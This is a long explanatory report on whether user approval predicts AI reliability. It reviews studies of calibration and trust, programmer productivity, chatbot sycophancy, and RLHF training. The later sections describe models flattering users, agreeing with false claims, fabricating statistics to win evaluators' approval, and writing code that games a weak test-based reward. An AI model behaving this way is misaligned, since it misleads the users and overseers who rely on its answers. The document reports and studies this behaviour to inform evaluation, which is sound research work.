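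That difference would reach twice its standard error with roughly 7,700 ratings of each system, which a popular chatbot can easily collect. But if the length or tone of the less reliable system's answers raises confidence by more than 0.03 standard deviations, that system will come out ahead however many ratings the developer collects. With a discrimination of 0.75, similar to that of the models' own confidence, this 0.03 margin would be about three times as large. The developer can partly correct approval for testers' errors, but only after measuring those errors.

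This calculation assumes that people judge answers from both systems in the same way and have no other evidence about them. Users who test the answers may judge them much better. For example, a programmer who runs code from an AI system learns more from the result than from the explanation that came with the code.

### Whether newer models express doubt better

The three models in the experiment are far less capable than today's. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for people to spot. People could still judge current models better if the models expressed doubt when they were likely to be wrong, and several studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether they do.

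*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 popular models, found that their confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models were not always better. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported suitably low confidence.

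*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset. Matching a model's wording to its stated confidence would therefore give users a better indication of its commitment than of its correctness.

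Good calibration alone doesn't tell users which answers to reject. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence typically scores 0.70 to 0.85 on this ability, called discrimination, for realistic factual questions. In a simulation at 0.71, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. A developer who made a chatbot this cautious could lose a lot of approval, since users would see every refusal but few of the errors it prevented.

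### Explanations and impressions of accuracy

Many designers hope that explanations will help people trust AI systems appropriately. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Most of the studies used questionnaires, and the analysis mainly concerns systems that classify or predict, not chatbots. The correlation also does not measure whether the additional trust was deserved, because explanations that increased trust in right and wrong outputs equally would contribute to it too.

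People's impressions of a system's accuracy can change even when its accuracy stays the same and they can see its errors. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, the researchers fixed each system's accuracy at 80% and asked people to estimate it after each of three rounds. When the system marked faces in photographs, the estimates fell between the first and third rounds. When another system sorted textbook passages by subject, people thought it had become more accurate. The researchers suggest that an obviously missed face leaves a worse impression than a debatable judgement about which words identify a passage's subject.

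People who redrew the boxes around faces also thought the system had worsened more than did people who only marked its results as right or wrong. The researchers think this is because correcting an error takes time and makes it memorable. A pilot that asks staff to correct every mistake might therefore produce lower approval for the same system than one that asks only for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

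In the skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues varied how the system was introduced to participants and which 15 cases they saw. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introduction added only about 3%. But the system's accuracy differed between sets, so the match would vary even if everyone gave the same ratings. The cases explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction another 5%, so the evidence that people noticed how well the system performed is weaker than the 31% suggests.

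The researchers found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, though they couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of this change. Participants also never found out which lesions were malignant, so they had little to learn from.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts can tell how much an AI tool helps them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the study with 16 programmers. They completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The programmers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor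 Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Among outside experts, economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

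Speed isn't the same as reliability, but a company deciding whether to keep a tool may well ask its staff whether the tool helps them. These programmers were well placed to judge the code, but they couldn't directly observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. Random assignment let the researchers compare times with and without AI on average, but someone who simply starts using a new tool has no such comparison.

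The trial was small, and the programmers reported their own working times, although they usually also recorded their screens. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown might not occur in other settings or with later models.

Later evidence suggests the tools have improved. In a February update on a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) reported that ten programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because more programmers were declining to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. When users approve of a tool this strongly, it is harder to find a control group to test whether their approval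 is justified.

The 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, because agents have since taken over much more of the work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026, though some of his colleagues disagree.

The gap between felt and measured benefit may still matter. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people may quickly finish tasks they would otherwise have considered not worth doing. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported at least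 a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results of the work for two of them and judged that both had overstated the increase.

Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and participants were being slowed down. The survey covered different people and used a different measure, so both results could be right. But programmers seem to have felt that AI was helping them both before and after it clearly began to help. A confidence gate in early 2025 would have approved tools that slowed the trial's participants down, although approving their successors on the same basis today would probably be right.

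### When trust does follow accuracy

People's trust responds to reliability when they can see results. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Yu and colleagues in which people worked repeatedly with an AI system. Their trust grew if the system was right at least 70% of the time and fell if it was less accurate. In a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, a model's stated and observed accuracy both affected trust more than the confidence it attached to each prediction. These results support using user approval to screen out systems that fail often and visibly.

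Systems of similar reliability are harder to compare. If a user checks 20 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time and 20 from one that is right 90% of the time, the better system will make fewer errors about 61% of the time, the same number 21% of the time, and more errors 17% of the time. Pooling the judgements of many such users would soon reveal the better system, because their mistakes are random.

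Seeing results promptly may not be enough for users' confidence to track reliability. In the rain experiment, people saw the weather straight after every forecast. One version paired the forecasts with random outcomes, yet the trust people reported did not appear to differ between versions. With only 30 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences. People may also find it hard to judge a probability from a few outcomes, since a 70% forecast of rain is not wrong just because the day stays dry.

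Expertise helps when it lets someone recognise an error. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* cites earlier research in which experts were more likely than novices to examine a system's outputs before deciding whether to rely on them. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit from self-rated expertise, but most of their participants lacked specialist knowledge. Experienced programmers are probably much better at judging whether code works than at judging how much time AI saved them.

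A general willingness to trust machines is a poor reason to exclude a tester. In one condition of an experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of the automation's failures, compared with 19% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they call for more research.

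User confidence is most useful as evidence of reliability when users see results soon, can recognise wrong ones, and have something to compare them with. A tool that corrects spreadsheet formulas may meet all three conditions. A tool that advises on pensions meets few of them, because the result may take decades to appear and the client never learns what different advice would have brought. In such cases users have to rely more on other cues, including whether the system agrees with them.

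### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrated trust is a sensible standard for "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. They doubt that it suits "large-world" problems, in which people may not know all the options or even what they want.

In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI system correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. Trust in the system was well calibrated on distance, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

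Measuring calibration requires a right answer, a stable standard and a fixed set of options. Benk and Sokol argue that large-world decisions often lack all of these, and that an AI system can change the user's goals and therefore the standard by which the user judges it. They propose paying more attention to how people frame decisions and choose strategies, and to whether AI can help with that. They acknowledge that this is difficult to evaluate and that, for example, few people would call a hiker's decision a success after an injury.

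Other researchers think trust calibration mainly needs a more precise definition. Guo and colleagues, whom Benk and Sokol cite, define proper reliance using known values for each outcome and an ideal decision-maker as the benchmark. Benk and Sokol reply that this definition works only once someone has settled what the decision is about.

The objection also applies to reliability, because nobody can count how often a system gives correct career advice if there is no agreed right answer. But this doesn't make approval a better substitute, because if a chatbot can change what its users want, their approval is less independent of the chatbot than a separate test would be. Many open-ended decisions also depend on checkable facts, such as the salary for a job or the length of a path, and a developer can test a system's reliability on those even when the decision itself has no correct answer.

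## Why agreement and flattery win approval

A user who can't check an answer can still notice whether it agrees with them. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It is one of the best-measured forms of appeal. A sycophantic chatbot may accept a false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France, or validate something the user has done or plans to do, such as cutting off a friend.

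A reply can validate the user while contradicting what they said. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". Conduct is harder to judge than a factual claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France, so researchers usually compare a model's verdict with those of people who have no stake in the matter.

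### Agreement with false claims

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides much of the early evidence that people reward agreement. All five chatbots in the study showed sycophancy. When a user doubted its answer and asked if it was sure, Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from one of Anthropic's preference datasets. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that annotators preferred a response, if the other features stayed the same.

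Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators preferred. No single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses. Their choices therefore reflected both reliability and appeal, and agreement was only one source of appeal.

The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also tended to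 prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The comparison favored the sycophantic answers, because the researchers chose each one from 4,096 attempts by its reward-model score, while people wrote the bare corrections without such selection. The 95% therefore probably reflects the corrections' lack of explanation as much as a preference for agreement. A truthful system that explains why the user is wrong can apparently win back much of the approval it loses.

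Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when selecting for approval increases agreement with false beliefs. If a reward model picks the best of N answers, then

change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(agrees, U^(N−1)),

where "agrees" is 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't, and U is the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher. This has the same form as the Robertson–Price identity, with single answers in place of whole systems. Selection increases agreement only if agreeing answers are over-represented among those with the highest scores.

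The researchers measured how often that happens using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the others, so the same reward model can make a chatbot more truthful about some misconceptions and less truthful about others.

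Counting votes can give a different result from averaging scores. Suppose readers compare an agreeing answer with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The agreeing answer wins about 54% of the votes. Under the usual formula for reward models, however, the corrections have a slightly higher average score than the agreeing answer, because the tenth scores so much higher. A deployment decision based on votes would therefore favour agreement, while training on the scores would favour correction.

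Shapira and colleagues also suggest that some annotators reward agreement because they share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as users do when they give a thumbs-up or vote on LMArena. This matters for confidence gates, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers judged replies to someone else's misconception, so their choices may understate how much ordinary users reward agreement.

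### Validation of the user's conduct

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers tested them on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

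On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They sided with 51% of the forum writers and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, because the researchers report each model's difference from the human rate. The human rate was 39% for the requests for advice and zero for the forum posts, so a ratio would be meaningless for the posts.

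The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged them wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI system. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The October 2025 preprint covered only the first and third experiments, which had 1,604 participants.

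The table shows the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
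| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Compared with disapproving replies, sycophantic replies lowered participants' willingness to repair the relationship by 10% to 28% and raised rated quality by 9% to 15%. They also raised intention to return by 13% in the first and third experiments. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

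The rise in participants' trust in the models' competence matters most for a confidence gate. Asking testers whether a system was capable, instead of whether they enjoyed using it, would still have favoured the sycophantic replies, even in the imagined conflicts, where those replies contradicted the forum's consensus. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

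Changing the tone probably wouldn't solve the problem. Whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like had no significant overall effect on rated quality, trust or intention to return. A system that drops the compliments and exclamation marks but gives the same verdicts may therefore keep most of its unearned approval.

### How much depends on the comparison

In a published comment, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts the experimental results but raises questions about the method. Meng argues, in a passage quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not represent how people talk to each other, since people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that reducing sycophancy could reduce the perceived empathy and usability that lead people to adopt these systems.

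In their published response, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose uninvolved third parties because many people see AI as neutral, and the results held when they used crowd workers' judgements instead. The dispute affects how to interpret the 49% but matters little for the three experiments, which compared one reply with another.

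A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the measured effect may come from people marking down a chatbot that criticised them rather than marking up one that praised them. The researchers found that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral version, in which the model removed validating language from its replies in a second pass. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two versions. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognising their strengths. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 and not statistically significant.

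In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of an AI system, and then chose which they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

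These results suggest that participants' dislike of disapproval explains part of the extra trust in competence that Cheng and colleagues measured. They don't prove it, because rating advice isn't the same as rating the adviser's ability. They do show that the wording of the question matters. A deployment gate based on which system people wanted to keep using would have selected the sycophantic version, while one based on their answers about practical advice would have shown little difference.

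### Whether users notice flattery or tire of it

People can recognise strong sycophancy when researchers ask about it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones on a questionnaire about uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The difference was larger for agreement (2.17) than for excitement (0.46).

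People who notice flattery don't necessarily disapprove of it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who stopped trusting ChatGPT's evaluations because it praised everything. Other users valued the validation, and some compared it to established principles of psychotherapy. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a problem with trust, though people who had stopped trusting ChatGPT may also have stopped discussing it.

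Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the appeal of a sycophantic chatbot fades over time. Their three-week experiment assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations about personal matters. The sycophantic group felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster than in the neutral group. Mood and certainty stayed level or fell slightly. Throughout, the sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and intended more strongly to follow the advice.

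A pilot lasting a few weeks would therefore probably not show that users were tiring of flattery. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether they would leave, because participants received a bonus for completing all the sessions. Three weeks is also short compared with a subscription that lasts years.

The pilot could also miss harm outside the conversations. By the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Users may have no reason to connect slightly less satisfying time with friends to a chatbot they like.

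### More flattery without more approval

Making an already agreeable chatbot more sycophantic may not make it more popular. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. The researchers tested each version's accuracy when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the versions.

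| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to the objective version | Satisfaction, relative to the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The ratings are on five-point scales. People also trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the ordinary one. The ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones did not differ significantly on any of these ratings. However, with about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed modest differences.

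Deployment decisions based on these ratings would have ruled out the version that best withstood pressure. The ratings also gave little basis for choosing between the ordinary version and one that almost always gave way, possibly because the ordinary version already agreed with users enough to get most of the approval that agreement can bring. On three sets of test questions, it gave the answer matching the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would do so about 50% of the time.

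Participants didn't see the accuracy tests, so the experiment doesn't show that they would knowingly choose wrong answers. The instructions changed both warmth and agreement, so the objective version may have lost approval because of how it expressed disagreement. But developers can make the same error if they have testers judge a system in pleasant conversations and then release it for work in which users may insist on something false.

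Sycophancy doesn't always make users' work worse. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the versions. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, but a company that wanted help with routine emails might lose little by choosing the version its staff liked best.

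### From personal advice to tasks with right answers

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against, so higher approval for a sycophantic reply doesn't by itself show that users preferred a less reliable system. One partial test of reliability is to describe the same conflict to a model from each side. When Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 conflicts, the ordinary version of the model told both parties they were not at fault in 25% of them, and the version instructed to be strongly sycophantic did so in 63%. Sometimes neither party is at fault, but that can't explain why the rate rose so much when only the instructions changed.

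In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but someone who guessed "increasing by two" might next see 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules.

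The researchers prove that such examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, if that person thinks they are a fair sample. Suppose the user picks a guess in proportion to how likely they think each rule is, and the chatbot generates an example from that guess. Then for every possible rule h, on average,

E[P(h | example)] = P(h).

Each user keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes more certain of it, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

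In the experiment, 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions about which examples to give. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group and rose by 5 in the GPT-5.1 group. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses.

This kind of sycophancy would be hard for a tester to catch by checking each example for errors, because an example can satisfy the true rule and still mislead. The main outcomes didn't include approval of the chatbot, but the dropout rates hint at it. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. A deployment test that counted continued use might therefore have favoured the confirming chatbot, though people could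 have left the random group for other reasons.

Models also accept misleading suggestions on professional questions. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on diagnostic cases that included such suggestions. Sycophancy rates ranged from 12.5% for Grok with an ordinary misleading cue to 54.0% for Gemini when the cue carried authority. Authority nearly tripled the odds of a sycophantic answer. If the same happens in a hospital pilot, a senior doctor who states a diagnosis before asking the system may mostly hear their own view repeated.

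These rates don't measure whether doctors would approve of the answers. Professionals can often recognise a mistake and may face consequences for missing one, so agreement probably wins less approval from them than from someone seeking reassurance about a quarrel. The personal-advice experiments are a better guide to factual work when the user already has an opinion and can't easily check the answer.

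Researchers have to separate sycophancy from ordinary ignorance to measure how much sycophancy damages reliability. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes doing this by asking each question with and without a mistaken belief from the user. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong without the belief and 32 wrong with it, the belief accounts for the 12 additional errors.

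When users express no opinion, sycophantic instructions may do little harm. All four of Naveed and Fain's versions scored between 53% and 54.4% on a general knowledge test with neutrally worded questions. The overall loss of reliability therefore depends on how often users express mistaken beliefs. If one question in ten came from a user who kept insisting on a wrong answer, and the versions did equally well on the rest, the objective version's 22-point lead under pressure would shrink to about two points overall.

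Testers could easily miss that difference, especially if they know the subject well. When a tester states a correct opinion, a system that simply agrees will give the right answer. To find out whether it would also agree with a mistake, the tester has to say something false.

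## How training on approval shapes systems before they reach the gate

A deployment gate can only accept or reject finished systems. By the time a chatbot reaches one, its developer has usually trained it on some form of approval. This training shapes a system much more strongly than selection does, as Meta's work with heart reactions illustrated.

The difference is partly one of scale. Han and colleagues ran roughly 10,000 training steps. Each step used 128 prompts, and the program kept the best of four responses to each prompt, which makes about five million candidate responses in total. Each step also makes the rewarded kind of response slightly more common, so the next step starts from a changed model.

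A standard result shows how strong the effect can become. RLHF usually maximises the average reward-model score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the size of that penalty, the best possible model under this rule gives each response a

new probability proportional to old probability × e^(score/β).

Suppose a trick appears in one response in a thousand and raises the score by one point. At the training optimum, it appears in about 5% of responses with β at 0.25 and about 96% with β at 0.1. Real training stops short of this optimum, but choosing among ten versions at the gate could hardly make the trick more common if they all used it about 0.1% of the time.

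Training on approval can reinforce a trick that nobody has noticed. As with agreement in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, a trait only has to appear occasionally in the starting model's responses and score better than average when it does. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The word appeared in 0.72% of the baseline model's responses, 2.0% after training with a moderate weight on hearts and 2.8% with a strong one. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, the strongly trained version repeatedly answered gibberish by saying goodbye.

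### When the gate shares the raters' blind spots

A gate can catch flaws produced by training only if its testers notice things that the raters missed. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and makes 30 obvious errors and 10 hidden ones. Testers approve every correct answer, 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the hidden ones, for a total of 72 answers. Now suppose that training on the approval of similar people turns 20 of the obvious errors into hidden ones. The model still answers 60 questions correctly, but the testers now approve 88 answers, and the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 30% to 70%.

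Suppose instead that the testers had accepted 30% of both kinds of error. They would have approved 72 answers before training and 72 after it, and rightly concluded that nothing had improved. These testers start out no more careful than the others, but they don't make the same mistakes as the raters.

The overlap is complete if a developer uses one score for both jobs, as Han and colleagues proposed for predicted hearts. The correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes in hearts came from ten versions that Meta had not trained directly on that score. It is weak evidence about versions trained on the score for thousands of steps, because they may have learned to exploit its errors.

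Meta later ran into this problem in another product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model built from user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, built from conversations with internal testers, did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live A/B test, the share of people who engaged with the characters hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

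The live test exposed the problem because its errors differed from those of the first reward model. But because it measured engagement, it could show that users were losing interest, not that the characters were telling them something false. Abilities that engagement doesn't depend on may also decline unnoticed unless the developer tests them separately, as Meta did. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while Meta's baseline Llama model scored 68.0%. Training for engagement did not make everything else worse, since the rate at which the characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over much the same period.

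### Making wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training can make people worse at judging a model. They distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct, and the human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward, which RLHF maximises, is an automatic substitute for human judgement.

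In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to difficult problems. Each problem had an average of 34 tests. A solution had to pass all of them to be correct, but only the two simplest to earn the training reward. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

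For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, points | Wrong judgements, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
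|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward. After training, the readers in the first row were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

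Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

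The trained programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators relied more on running tests. Incorrect programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its failure was easy for the evaluator to see.

The programming task also indicates how far the blind spots overlapped. The evaluators' judgements had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test reward, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators, but only 0.49 with actual correctness. A program that satisfied the training reward was therefore more likely to satisfy a human evaluator than its correctness alone would suggest.

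Wen and colleagues point out that checking a few outputs by hand usually reveals when a model has learned to exploit its reward, but that the developers doing the checking are people too and may accept the same errors. An automatic method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity was close to guessing on Wen and colleagues' programming model, though it had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

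In an experiment reported in an appendix, the researchers trained the models on the true reward instead. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this reward did not encourage good explanations, so evaluators often found the models' explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". A confidence gate would probably have selected the models trained for approval over those trained for correctness.

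### Problems with the experiment

The reading results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code behind them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog-track post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, or word fragments, although the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument.

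The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check whether the answers were right. Training could still make the arguments sound more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original training, their models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave both models the full story. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. Giving the right answer may be the easiest way for a model to be convincing when it can find that answer.

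This re-examination also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues had a tight computing budget and repeated only one of the three settings, without human evaluators. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but doesn't reproduce the original pattern on its own. No one checked whether people found the new model's wrong answers more convincing, which was the original study's main finding.

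The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training, so how much these limits contributed is unknown.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this, and that a developer would normally treat such missing information as a major bug. They seem right about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give both models the information they need. But the original setup may still resemble cases where raters judge a summary without reading the document.

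The human measurements still stand. After these models were trained, people accepted more of their wrong outputs, while correctness barely changed. This shows that approval training can have this effect when neither the model nor its rater can check the facts, but not how often ordinary RLHF has it. The effects are probably larger than they would be in a sound setup. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

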